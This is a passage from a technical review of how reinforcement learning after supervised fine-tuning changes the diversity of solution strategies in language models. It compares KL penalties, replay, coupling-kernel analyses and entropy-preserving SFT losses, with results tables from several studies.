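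Their diversity measure is the chance that two correct responses to the same problem use different strategies (1 minus the collision probability). It doesn't depend directly on accuracy. If three strategies account for 98%, 1% and 1% of the correct responses, the score is 0.04. If they account for 40%, 30% and 30%, it is 0.66.

The alternative to the KL penalty was replay. Whenever the model finds a new correct strategy for a training problem, replay stores one example of it, up to 16 per problem. It then adds a loss that raises the average log-probability per token of the stored examples, with equal weight for each strategy. Leaving aside the adjustment for length, if k stored strategies have a total probability P, this loss is

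average of −log p = −log P + log k + KL(uniform ‖ shares among the stored strategies).

Replaying each stored strategy equally often raises the total probability of these strategies and spreads it more evenly among them. A strategy that the model found once is replayed as often as one it found a thousand times, so the amount of training a strategy gets no longer depends on how often the model samples it.

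D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tried six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, with the initial policy as the reference. The table compares β = 0.3 with replay.

| Task | Method | Diversity | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
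| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the initial policy's diversity was already 0.91, so the penalty only had to preserve it. It did, and Pass@8 was slightly higher than with replay. On MathIR, the penalty preserved somewhat more diversity than replay but left Pass@8 far lower. A strong penalty limits accuracy even at the optimum. At β = 0.3, the odds of a correct response can rise only 28-fold, so a problem that the reference solves once in 1,000 attempts can reach at most about 2.7% accuracy and a Pass@8 of 0.20. On Graph, every tested β gave a worse combination of diversity and Pass@8 than replay.

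Matching replay's diversity with a KL penalty lowered accuracy on average across the three tasks where the initial diversity was measurable. But the result depended heavily on the reference, and the penalty did better than replay on PantryPlan and on a Python task.

Across all five ModeBench tasks, replay raised average diversity from 0.004 to 0.372 and average Pass@8 by 34 percentage points compared with Dr. GRPO without a penalty. Weighting strategies equally contributed to the diversity. When d'Aliberti and colleagues weighted each strategy by how often the model found it, eight samples contained 0.32 fewer additional correct strategies per problem, but Pass@8 did not clearly differ.

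Replay also helped on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, where the checker tests only the final answer. On AMC23, Dr. GRPO lowered Pass@32 from 0.875 to 0.767, but with replay it was 0.850. Balancing several methods can't explain this improvement, because with such a checker the buffer holds only one example per problem.

Unlike a KL penalty towards the SFT model, replay can make the strategies' shares more even than they were when RL began. But its buffer stores only what the model finds during training, so replay can't restore a strategy that never appears in the samples, though a single success is enough for it to strengthen one that SFT reduced to 1%. A KL penalty towards an earlier model uses a reference that still gives such a missing strategy some probability, but the usual estimators of the penalty also need a sample of the strategy before they can raise its probability directly.

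## What changes when the policy is a language model

In the bandit, there is only one problem, each answer has its own logit, and answers interact only through the softmax. A language model generates each response token by token, using weights it shares across responses and problems. Despite these differences, the most common answer largely keeps its advantage, but the average update can now favour the rarer of two equally good answers.

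### Two ways to measure the size of an update

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* models training as a replicator flow, an equation from evolutionary biology. Each response grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward:

rate of change of log pᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.

The probabilities of two correct responses grow at the same proportional rate, so on average GRPO leaves their ratio unchanged. In the bandit analysis, by contrast, the more probable of two good arms gains on the other. Suppose two good arms have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a bad arm has 0.5. Gradient ascent on the logits raises the first good logit by 0.15η and the second by 0.10η, so the ratio of their probabilities rises above 3 to 2. The replicator flow raises both log-probabilities by 0.5η, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 2.

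Both rules climb in the direction of steepest increase in accuracy, but they measure the length of a step differently. Measured in logits, doubling a rare answer's probability costs about the same however rare it is. The replicator flow uses the Shahshahani metric, in which a change Δp has squared length Σ(Δp)²/p, so doubling an answer's probability costs less the rarer the answer is. This exactly offsets the disadvantage of being sampled less often. (The same rule is also known as the natural policy gradient.)

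The paper also analyses STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which finetunes a model on its own correct responses, and DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For two correct responses, the paper gives the following rates of change of log(p₁/p₂), where q is the error rate and g is a decreasing function.

| Method | Rate | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
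| STaR | (p₁ − p₂)/(1 − q) | The leader takes over |
| GRPO | 0 | Only noise changes the ratio |
| DPO | g(log p₁) − g(log p₂) | The probabilities become equal |

The contrast between STaR and GRPO comes from how the paper scores them. STaR's average update is the gradient of log accuracy, which is REINFORCE's average update divided by accuracy. STaR therefore leaves the ratio unchanged in the replicator geometry too. In logits, its pull is q(p₁ − p₂)/(1 − q), which fades as errors disappear. The DPO result relies on comparing all responses with one fixed reference value. Actual DPO compares each response with its own probability under the reference model, which would pull the ratio towards the reference model's ratio rather than equality.

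If GRPO has no average effect on the ratio, only sampling noise can reduce diversity. In the paper's noise model, each step moves the policy a fraction η of the way towards the frequencies in the latest batch. With two equally likely correct responses, no errors, batches of eight and η = 0.1, one response would take over after about 1,100 steps on average. But GRPO's noise comes only from groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses, so it fades as errors become rarer, and this model overstates the drift late in training.

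Language model training follows neither rule exactly. Developers usually use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Adam's steps are not steepest ascent in either the logits or the Shahshahani metric, and they adjust network weights rather than a separate logit for each whole response.

### Choosing a method and carrying it out

A language model usually chooses a method early in a response and makes its mistakes later, whereas in the bandit the good and bad arms share a single softmax. If two of the model's methods succeed equally often, choosing one over the other doesn't improve accuracy, so the average policy gradient on that choice is zero, even in logits, and the direct pull towards the more common method disappears.

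An indirect pull replaces it, because the model practises the common method more. Let w be the share of samples that use method A, and let s_A and s_B be the success rates of the two methods. Suppose the choice of method and the success of each method have separate logits. Leaving out a common factor, the average updates are

- rate of change of log[w/(1 − w)] = w(1 − w)(s_A − s_B),
- rate of change of log[s_A/(1 − s_A)] = w · s_A(1 − s_A),
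- rate of change of log[s_B/(1 − s_B)] = (1 − w) · s_B(1 − s_B).

Suppose the policy initially chooses method A 60% of the time and method B 40%, and each succeeds 50% of the time. Method A improves faster because it is sampled more often, and its higher success rate then increases its probability. Solving the equations numerically gives a split of about 69/31 when the overall error rate reaches 10% and 84/16 when it reaches 1%. The bandit gave 69/31 and 83/17, so the two models agree closely, although method A gains probability for a different reason in each.

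The result changes if training on one method also improves the other. Two methods for solving an equation may both depend on careful arithmetic, so an update that improves arithmetic helps both. Shared skills like this weaken the policy's tendency to shift towards the more common method. If the two success rates always rise together, that tendency disappears and the split stays at 60/40.

The rarer method can also gain share if it is more reliable. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* derives this for groups of responses under GRPO. The log-ratio of two strategies' probabilities changes at κ times the difference between their success rates, where κ is the same factor that multiplies the policy gradient in the bandit. But an initial advantage in reliability may not last. Suppose SFT leaves method A with 90% of the samples and a success rate of 50%, and method B with 10% and a success rate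 of 80%. In the three equations above, B's share rises only to about 11% before practice makes A as reliable as B, and then B's share falls. If practice can't remove A's failures because they are built into the method, B keeps its advantage and eventually takes over.

### How an update spreads to other responses

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* describes the effect of shared weights with a coupling kernel. For response i, let Uᵢ = ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to all the weights. The coupling of two responses is the inner product

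Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ.

An update on response j with advantage Aⱼ changes the log-probability of response i by approximately η · Aⱼ · Kᵢⱼ. Reinforcing response j therefore also raises the log-probability of response i if the coupling Kᵢⱼ is positive, and lowers it if Kᵢⱼ is negative.

Each idealised rule corresponds to a particular kernel. With one logit per answer, an answer's coupling with itself is 1 − 2pᵢ + Σp², which approaches 1 + Σp² as the answer becomes rarer. Under the replicator flow, it is 1/pᵢ − 1, which grows without limit. A network trained by plain gradient descent can't reproduce this growth for whole responses. If each token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of 0.9, then 1/p is about 10⁴⁶. But if the gradient for each token is bounded, the squared length of the gradient of the response's log-probability grows at most with the square of the number of tokens.

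The coupling between different wordings of one method matters more for diversity. The paper defines a strategy by how updates affect responses, not by what the responses mean. Two responses are neighbours if their coupling is positive and their couplings with every other examined response differ by at most a fraction ε of the largest coupling. A can be a neighbour of B, and B of C, without A being a neighbour of C, so the definition puts two responses in the same strategy only if they have exactly the same neighbours.

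To test whether these groups match ordinary solution methods, the paper had DeepSeek-V4-Pro sort Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct responses to problems from MATH-500 by method. With ε = 0.05, the groups corresponded to distinct methods. Coupling was much more positive between responses that used the same method than between responses that used different methods, where it was weak or negative. Responses that use the same method also share phrases and intermediate results, so some of the coupling may reflect common text.

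This evidence supports treating a strategy as a single arm. Suppose any two responses within a strategy have coupling c, and responses from different strategies have none. Under GRPO, the average update then widens the gap between two strategies that always succeed by

η · c · κ · q · (share of all samples using A − share using B),

which is the bandit formula multiplied by c. A strategy with three wordings at 10% each, which lost ground to a single wording at 20% when each had its own logit, now gains, because its wordings move together. The replicator result would return if rarer strategies had stronger internal coupling, in inverse proportion to their probability.

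### The strategy-collapse theorems

The same paper uses the kernel to argue that GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, concentrate almost all probability on one strategy per problem. Its main theorem assumes plain gradient descent, an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1, and the scale conditions

η ≪ clipping range < 1 ≪ response length ≪ 1/η ≪ (response length)³.

A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and responses of 1,000 tokens satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem then implies that one strategy holds nearly all the probability well before step 1,000 and, with high probability, keeps it until step 1,000,000.

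The proof tracks a weighted average of the strategies' fitness, defined as each strategy's average advantage. This average tends to rise until one strategy dominates, provided that no two strategies have equal fitness. The lemma that exact ties have probability zero relies on the ratio between a response's new and old probability varying continuously. Under GRPO, however, that ratio doesn't affect fitness away from the clipping limits. With binary rewards, two strategies that always succeed have the same fitness, and the weighted average stops rising at any split between them. The proof therefore covers selection for the more reliable strategy when success rates differ, but not the removal of an equally good one, a case that the bandit theorems of Mei and colleagues also leave out.

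The proof also uses two incompatible sizes for a single update. To show fast concentration, it assumes one step changes log-probabilities by about η times the squared response length. In the example this is 1, which is too large for the first-order approximations that the whole argument relies on. Elsewhere it assumes a change of about η, but at that rate 1,000 steps would move log-probabilities by only about 0.001, far too little for any strategy to take over.

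A second theorem gives the minimum number of usable strategies, counted over the whole benchmark, that a given accuracy requires. The paper argues that concentration eventually violates this minimum and that accuracy must then collapse. But a model with only one strategy for each problem can still meet the minimum. For 500 problems and 80% accuracy, the formula requires at most about 2 × 500^0.8 ≈ 290 strategies, and such a model has 500. The paper's experiments do show sudden falls in accuracy late in training, for Qwen and Phi models under GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and under GRPO with either of two penalties, but the two theorems don't explain them.

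The third theorem concerns those penalties, KL and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. JS divergence compares two distributions with their average and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, so a JS penalty is at most 0.69β. Under the theorem, with a JS penalty as with a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. Equally rewarded strategies again keep the same proportions relative to one another as in the reference policy.

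The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, controls which strategies the model samples. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short method hints for each problem, and the model produces a separate group of responses for each hint. A rare method therefore gets as many attempts as a common one. An extra loss then balances the methods' growth:

KL(uniform ‖ softmax(z − z_ref)),

where z contains the average log-probability of each method's correct responses under the current policy, and z_ref contains the same averages under the model before RL. The loss is zero when all methods have grown equally since the start, so it preserves the earlier balance and doesn't try to make the methods equally likely.

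On AIME 2026, Mesh Learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B to 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best baseline, and its Pass@128 was 32.6 points higher. GRPO with the hints but without the balancing loss stayed at 43.3%. This suggests that balancing matters, although the benchmark has only 30 problems. Accuracy and Pass@k also don't show how evenly the model divides its correct responses among methods. The model proposes its own method at test time, so the gain doesn't depend on receiving hints then.

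### Interference between problems

Coupling also occurs between responses to different problems. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, use the same inner product to study how training on one problem changes the probability of correct solutions to another. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They sampled four responses to each problem from the base model, then tracked how the probabilities of these responses changed during training.

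Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose throughout training, but Pass@256 fell below that of the base model after about 300 steps and kept falling. The base model's correct solutions became less likely, and later updates changed the probabilities of responses outside the training batch more than earlier ones did. Nguyen and colleagues call it negative interference when training on some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. Between pairs of checkpoints, Pass@128 tended to fall more when interference was stronger.

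These measurements don't fully separate interference from ordinary sharpening. A correct solution can become less likely because the model now solves the same problem another way, and sharpening could lower both the probability of old solutions and Pass@k. Nguyen and colleagues found more direct support for interference when they trained only on problems with a low success rate and added a forward KL penalty. Pass@k improved during training, whereas it declined with GRPO, though the penalty may account for part of this difference.

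The mechanism favours problems that the base model can already solve. Under GRPO, a problem with success rate p pushes on any other response with an average strength of

κ · p(1 − p) · (average coupling with the problem's correct responses − average coupling with its wrong ones).

For groups of eight, κp(1 − p) is 0.465 when p = 0.5 and 0.0026 when p = 0.001, so the easier problem's push is about 175 times as strong for the same difference in coupling. A hard problem's own rare successes therefore help it little, and a small negative coupling with easier problems can outweigh that help.

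*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* draws a similar conclusion about strategies. It computes a strategy's fitness over the whole training set, so a correct but specialised method can lose probability to one that works on more problems. Suppose method A leads 90/10 on nine tenths of the problems, method B leads 90/10 on the rest, both methods always succeed, and all errors come from a single bad arm. If each problem has separate logits, the method that starts ahead on a problem stays ahead. If a single shared logit shifts the choice between A and B on every problem, the average pull on it is proportional to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64 in A's favour, so A gains probability even on the problems where it started with only 10%.

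A method that is rare on one problem can become more common there because the language model uses it successfully on others, which couldn't happen with a separate bandit for each problem. But the same process removes methods that are common on only a few problems, so variety can rise on one problem while falling across the dataset.

The growing influence of each update also suggests that the gradients of different responses become more alike during training. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* measures this similarity within a group using the Mirrored Entanglement Index, the squared length of the summed logit gradients divided by the sum of their individual squared lengths. The index is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and equals the group size if they are identical. In GRPO runs, it crossed an alarm level of 1.013 before accuracy collapsed.

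### When token entropy falls or rises

At the level of single tokens, the effect of an update depends on whether it reinforces likely or unlikely tokens. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculate the change for a next-token distribution with entropy H, using natural logarithms. Raising only token k's logit by a small amount δ changes the entropy by

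−δ · S_k, where S_k = p_k(H + log p_k).

The entropy falls if p_k is above e^(−H) and rises if it is below. A GRPO update also lowers the logits of the other tokens, which changes the result to

−η · A · (S_k − average of S),

where A is the advantage and the average weights each token by its probability.

Take three tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so that H = 0.80. Reinforcing the first with an advantage of 1 lowers the entropy by 0.14η, while reinforcing the second raises it by 0.33η. If the advantage has nothing to do with which token the model chose, these effects cancel on average. Averaged over the model's own samples, the change in entropy is

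−η · covariance of A and S.

Entropy therefore falls when the tokens with high scores, which are usually the likely ones, also tend to have high advantages. Suppose the most likely token leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the other two 30% of the time. With these success rates as rewards, the average update lowers the entropy by 0.059η. If instead the second token succeeds 90% of the time and the others 30%, the entropy rises by 0.040η. Entropy can thus rise when the most likely token is often wrong and a less likely one works better, but it falls again if training continues until the better token dominates.

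Wang and colleagues also tested this account by discarding updates from tokens with extreme scores, which made entropy more stable during training. Their formula treats the logits at each position as independent, so it leaves out the effects of updates from other contexts. If several tokens lead to success equally often, the average update doesn't change the entropy at that position, just as it doesn't change the choice between two equally reliable methods.

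### How much of the sharpening argument survives

RL trains on what the model samples, so common methods get more practice. This is the most robust part of the bandit explanation, and it holds whether the most common method gains probability directly through its logit or indirectly by first becoming more reliable. It also explains why problems the model already solves contribute more updates than very hard ones. The speed of sharpening is much less certain, because it depends on the optimizer, on how much an update to one response also shifts others that use the same method, and on whether practice with one method improves another.

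When each problem is separate, neither the logit gradient nor the replicator flow favours the rarer of two equally rewarded answers. But when problems share weights, as they do in a language model, success on some problems can make a method that SFT made rare more likely on others. The update favours whichever methods work across the training problems, so it has no general tendency to restore diversity. Whether RL increases or reduces a particular model's diversity therefore depends partly on which strategies its SFT checkpoint still samples and which problems those strategies solve.

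## How the diversity of the SFT checkpoint changes what RL achieves

When researchers run the same RL on several SFT checkpoints of one model, the checkpoint that starts with the highest accuracy often doesn't end with it. Researchers have used such results as evidence that RL doesn't restore the diversity SFT removed, and that low diversity limits how much accuracy RL can add. Testing the first claim requires measuring diversity before and after RL, while testing the second requires checkpoints that differ in diversity and little else. Most experiments have measured only accuracy or Pass@k after RL, so they are better evidence about the second claim than the first.

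### PPO from successive SFT checkpoints

Dang and colleagues finetuned Qwen-2.5-0.5B for GSM8K, then continued training with PPO from checkpoints at different stages of SFT. Pass@1 kept improving during RL, but Pass@k at larger k could fall, so p must have fallen on some problems while rising on others, as in long SFT runs. SFT had already reduced Pass@k, and RL could reduce it further rather than restore it. These runs don't directly test the bandit theorem, because the theorem covers REINFORCE and GRPO, not PPO, and concerns the shares of different correct answers, which Pass@k doesn't measure.

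In separate GRPO runs, accuracy rose more slowly from the last SFT checkpoint than from an early one, and a model with averaged weights did better than either. Dang and colleagues attribute the slow rise to the last checkpoint's low coverage of possible solutions. This supports the claim that low diversity in the starting checkpoint limits what RL achieves, although the last checkpoint also started with higher accuracy and so had less room to improve.

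### Longer SFT for two code models

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, varied only the length of SFT. They finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and saved five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint for the same 400 steps of GRPO, with groups of eight, no KL penalty, and a reward only for programs that passed all tests. The RL stage used about 1,100 other problems, each of which a checkpoint from the middle of SFT had solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts. They did the same with four checkpoints of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and used three random seeds for both models.

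They tested every model on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval code benchmark with more tests per problem. They drew 128 samples per problem before and after RL, and 20 per problem every 50 steps during RL. The table gives averages over the three seeds.

| Model | SFT epochs | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@10 before RL | Peak Pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
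|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.932 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| Qwen | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.907 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| Qwen | 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.902 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.897 | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.351 | – | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0.383 | – | 0.860 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
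| DeepSeek | 3.8 | 0.413 | – | 0.852 | 0.881 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek | 5.8 | 0.413 | – | 0.854 | 0.888 | 0.875 |

For Qwen, extending SFT from 1.0 to 5.8 epochs raised Pass@1 before RL from 0.151 to 0.187 but lowered the peak Pass@10 during RL from 0.806 to 0.481. The peak also came earlier, at step 50 instead of step 250. The usual practice of choosing the checkpoint with the highest Pass@1 would have selected the worst starting point for RL in every seed. DeepSeek's peaks all lay between 0.861 and 0.891, without this inversion, and RL did not change how its checkpoints ranked by Pass@10.

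### When most groups carry no signal

Aphale and Liu attribute the difference between the two models to how many GRPO groups produce an update. By the formula for mixed groups, fewer than half of all groups of eight are mixed when accuracy is below 8.3% or above 91.7%, so most of them produce no update. The lower threshold is 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32.

DeepSeek's accuracy before RL was at least four times the threshold. Qwen's longest-trained checkpoint also started above it, at 18.7%, but in the seed that Aphale and Liu describe in detail, its accuracy fell to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200. At 2.0%, the formula predicts that 85% of groups provide no signal. Aphale and Liu argue that larger groups alone can't rescue a model far below the threshold. At this accuracy, though, groups of 32 would raise the share of groups with a signal from 15% to 48%, using four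 times as many samples.

The threshold can explain why such a model recovers slowly, but not why its accuracy fell. A group without a signal doesn't change the policy. Near-identical responses don't lower accuracy by themselves either, because p doesn't depend on how varied the responses are. Some updates must therefore have made correct programs less likely. More than half of the fall happened while accuracy was still above the threshold.

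An average accuracy above 8.3% doesn't guarantee a signal either, because the formula applies to each problem separately. If a model solves a fifth of its problems half the time and never solves the rest, its average accuracy is 10%, but only about 20% of its groups are mixed. Aphale and Liu also applied the formula to accuracy on the evaluation problems, but the GRPO groups came from different problems.

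### Two failed rescues

Aphale and Liu tried two remedies, with one seed each. The first was a KL penalty with β = 0.01, which lowered peak Pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461 for the longest-trained Qwen checkpoint and from 0.824 to 0.684 for the shortest-trained one. If the reference policy was the SFT checkpoint, as is usual, there is no theoretical reason to expect the penalty to increase diversity, because the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among equally rewarded responses. A strong enough penalty should still have prevented most of the fall in accuracy, but they tested only one value of β.

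They also repeated the 5.8-epoch SFT run with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the demonstrated token from 1 to 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the whole vocabulary. The resulting checkpoint had the highest entropy in the study and a Pass@1 of 0.600, more than three times that of any other Qwen checkpoint. Yet during RL its Pass@10 never exceeded 0.214.

Their explanation is that smoothing moved probability from correct tokens to useless ones, but that is hard to reconcile with a Pass@1 of 0.600. The threshold doesn't explain the failure either, since on a problem with 60% accuracy, about 98% of groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect answers. This model failed despite high accuracy and high entropy, which suggests that something other than a lack of diversity can disrupt RL in this setup.

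### How strong the inversion is

The inversion is much weaker in the final scores than in the peaks. After RL, the Pass@10 of the five Qwen checkpoints ranged only from 0.553 to 0.643. The checkpoints from the shortest and longest SFT runs differed by 4.4 points, or less than two of the 40 problems. The checkpoint trained for 1.9 epochs scored highest.

The test results during and after RL are also hard to reconcile. In the seed described in detail, the 20-sample tests at step 400 gave a Pass@10 of about 0.78 for the shortest SFT run and 0.33 for the longest. The 128-sample tests after RL gave three-seed averages of 0.597 and 0.553. The estimator has the same expected value for both sample sizes, so the number of samples can't explain the discrepancy, and Aphale and Liu offer no other reason for it.

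The longest-trained Qwen checkpoint also may not have been much less diverse in a useful sense. Before RL it had the highest Pass@10 of the five, and its Pass@64 was only 3.5 points below that of the shortest-trained one. Aphale and Liu base their claim of lost diversity on the entropy of the first response token, which fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. This doesn't measure how much the programs vary after that token.

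Across the 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed, higher entropy before RL was associated with a higher peak (rank correlation 0.69), and higher Pass@1 with a lower peak (−0.75). Any quantity that changes steadily with the length of SFT would show a similar correlation. The 3.8-epoch checkpoint partly separates entropy from the length of SFT, because its average entropy was higher than at 1.9 or 2.9 epochs but its peak was lower. Longer SFT could also harm RL in other ways, such as by reducing plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning.

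Pass@10 fell during RL for every Qwen checkpoint, by 2 to 15 points, and rose for every DeepSeek checkpoint, by at most 2.4 points. By this measure, RL restored no diversity in Qwen. The DeepSeek runs can't show recovery because longer SFT had not lowered Pass@10.

### Which SFT measures predict accuracy after RL

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, studied the same problem at a much larger scale, using more than a million GPU hours. They finetuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base in many different ways, trained the resulting models with GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For each SFT model, they ran RL at least four times and reported the best result.

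More SFT often raised accuracy before RL but lowered it after RL. Mistral's accuracy after SFT kept rising for up to four epochs on the same data, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving after two. In one comparison on MATH-500, Llama models trained on more varied examples without repetition were 5 points less accurate after SFT than models trained on repeated data, but 5.9 points more accurate after RL. Training on only the shortest solutions had a similar effect to repeating data. These solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly but then gains less from RL.

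However, more varied SFT data doesn't always give RL a better starting point. With the same amount of SFT compute, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

Kang and colleagues then tested how well Pass@1, Pass@64 and the SFT loss on held-out examples, all measured after SFT, predict the ranking after RL. The held-out loss rises when a model becomes so confident in its own solutions that it gives other valid ones a low probability. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the accuracy after RL, where 1 means the order is identical.

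| What varied during SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is missing from the lower rows because it isn't comparable between models trained on different kinds of examples. Each row covers only 10 to 17 SFT models, but Pass@64 did better than Pass@1 in all four. Its advantage was less consistent when Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the models and used it to predict the accuracy of the rest. For Mistral with varying numbers of examples and epochs, Pass@1 explained 29% of the variation, Pass@64 57% and held-out loss 79%, all with wide margins of error.

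A model with a high Pass@64 has some chance of solving many problems, and these are the problems where GRPO can find correct responses to reinforce. The results thus support the claim that the SFT checkpoint limits the accuracy RL can reach. They are weaker evidence about diversity itself, because Pass@64 doesn't measure how many strategies a model uses. A better SFT dataset could also raise both Pass@64 and accuracy after RL without one causing the other.

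Qwen3 is an exception to the general pattern. Every SFT run greatly improved its accuracy before RL, but after RL most of the resulting models were no better or worse than the base model trained directly with RL. Only training on the longest solutions, or on a mixture of the longest and shortest, gave a clear improvement. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of the prediction tests because its accuracy after RL varied little between most SFT runs.

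### SFT losses that preserve entropy

If low diversity holds RL back, an SFT loss that preserves diversity should lead to better results after the same RL. The simplest such loss adds an entropy bonus at every token. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning While Staying Curious* that this didn't help. A small bonus hardly changed the entropy, while a large one pushed some token distributions towards uniformity and made training unstable. A moderate bonus raised entropy but not Pass@32. The bonus applies equally to a digit in a calculation and to the choice of the next reasoning step, although only the reasoning step has several good options.

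Their method, CurioSFT, adds a second loss that pulls the model towards a teacher, a slowly updated copy of itself with a higher sampling temperature. Raising the temperature to τ replaces each probability p by p^(1/τ), rescaled to sum to 1. At τ = 1.5, probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% become about 79%, 17% and 4%, so the tokens keep the same ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that the temperature-scaled distribution is the closest to the original in KL divergence among all distributions with at least a given increase in entropy.

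CurioSFT chooses the temperature separately for each token. If the teacher's entropy at a token is H, the method aims to raise it by

0.5 · σ(2(H − 1.2)) nats,

where σ is the logistic function. The target increase is 0.04 nats for a token the model is certain about and 0.46 nats for one with an entropy of 2.4. The model thus stays confident about facts and arithmetic while keeping its options open at points where solutions branch.

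*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts PPO's clipping to SFT. Its loss stops pushing up a demonstrated token's probability once it is more than 28% above its value under a recent copy of the model. For example, a token with a probability of 0.5 under the copy gets no further push above 0.64 until the copy is updated. The limit never affects tokens with a probability above 0.78 under the copy, because a 28% increase would take them past 1. In the paper's experiments, entropy fell sharply after each epoch of ordinary SFT but changed smoothly with the clipped loss.

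An earlier method, GEM (Ziniu Li and colleagues, 2024), combines reverse KL with an entropy term to keep the model from becoming overconfident. DFT, another alternative, weights each token's update by the probability the model already gives that token. Wang and colleagues compared all of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used each one to finetune the model on 46,000 math problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then ran 500 steps of GRPO.

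| SFT loss | Token entropy after SFT (nats) | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| Proximal SFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

CurioSFT finished RL 5.0 points above ordinary SFT, but it had started 2.5 points ahead, so only half of its final lead arose during RL. Entropy did not predict the final ranking well. GEM had by far the highest entropy and came third, while proximal SFT came second with almost the same entropy as ordinary SFT. The base model's token entropy was only 0.15, and even ordinary SFT doubled it. GRPO applied directly to the base model reached 47.3%, which was lower than SFT alone.

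CurioSFT's lead over ordinary SFT also grew during RL on two other models, from 1.6 to 2.3 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and from 0.5 to 2.0 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each SFT step took about 25% longer with CurioSFT.

Zhu and colleagues' own results are better evidence that an SFT loss can prepare a model for RL without first making it more accurate. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proximal SFT started RL one point behind ordinary SFT (47.0% against 48.0%) and finished 0.9 points ahead (53.3% against 52.4%). On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it went from 0.9 points behind to 1.2 points ahead. The proximal models also kept a higher entropy during RL. But clipping limits every kind of change to the model, so the advantage might come from better preserving other abilities rather than diversity. For example, the proximal models followed instructions far better than the ordinary SFT models both before and after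 RL.

*SED-SFT* adds a penalty of (p − ½)² to the SFT loss, where p is the probability of the demonstrated token. In its main setting, the penalty applies only to the 30% of positions where the model's two most likely tokens have the lowest combined probability. Although the penalty is smallest at p = 0.5, the combined loss −log p + (p − ½)² still has its minimum at p = 1. What changes is the upward push on the token's logit, which becomes

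(2p + 1)(1 − p)²

instead of 1 − p. At p = 0.5 the two are equal, but at p = 0.9 the push drops from 0.10 to 0.028. The penalty thus slows the growth of confidence without removing the incentive for it, and a long enough SFT run could still narrow the model.

The next table compares SED-SFT with other losses on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Accuracy is averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks. Self-BLEU measures how much the Llama model's responses overlap in wording, so lower values mean more variety.

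| SFT loss | Self-BLEU (Llama) | Llama after SFT | Llama after RL | Qwen after SFT | Qwen after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.1 | 22.3% | 35.7% | 43.3% | 56.0% |
| DFT | 51.3 | 25.4% | 31.0% | 54.2% | 55.4% |
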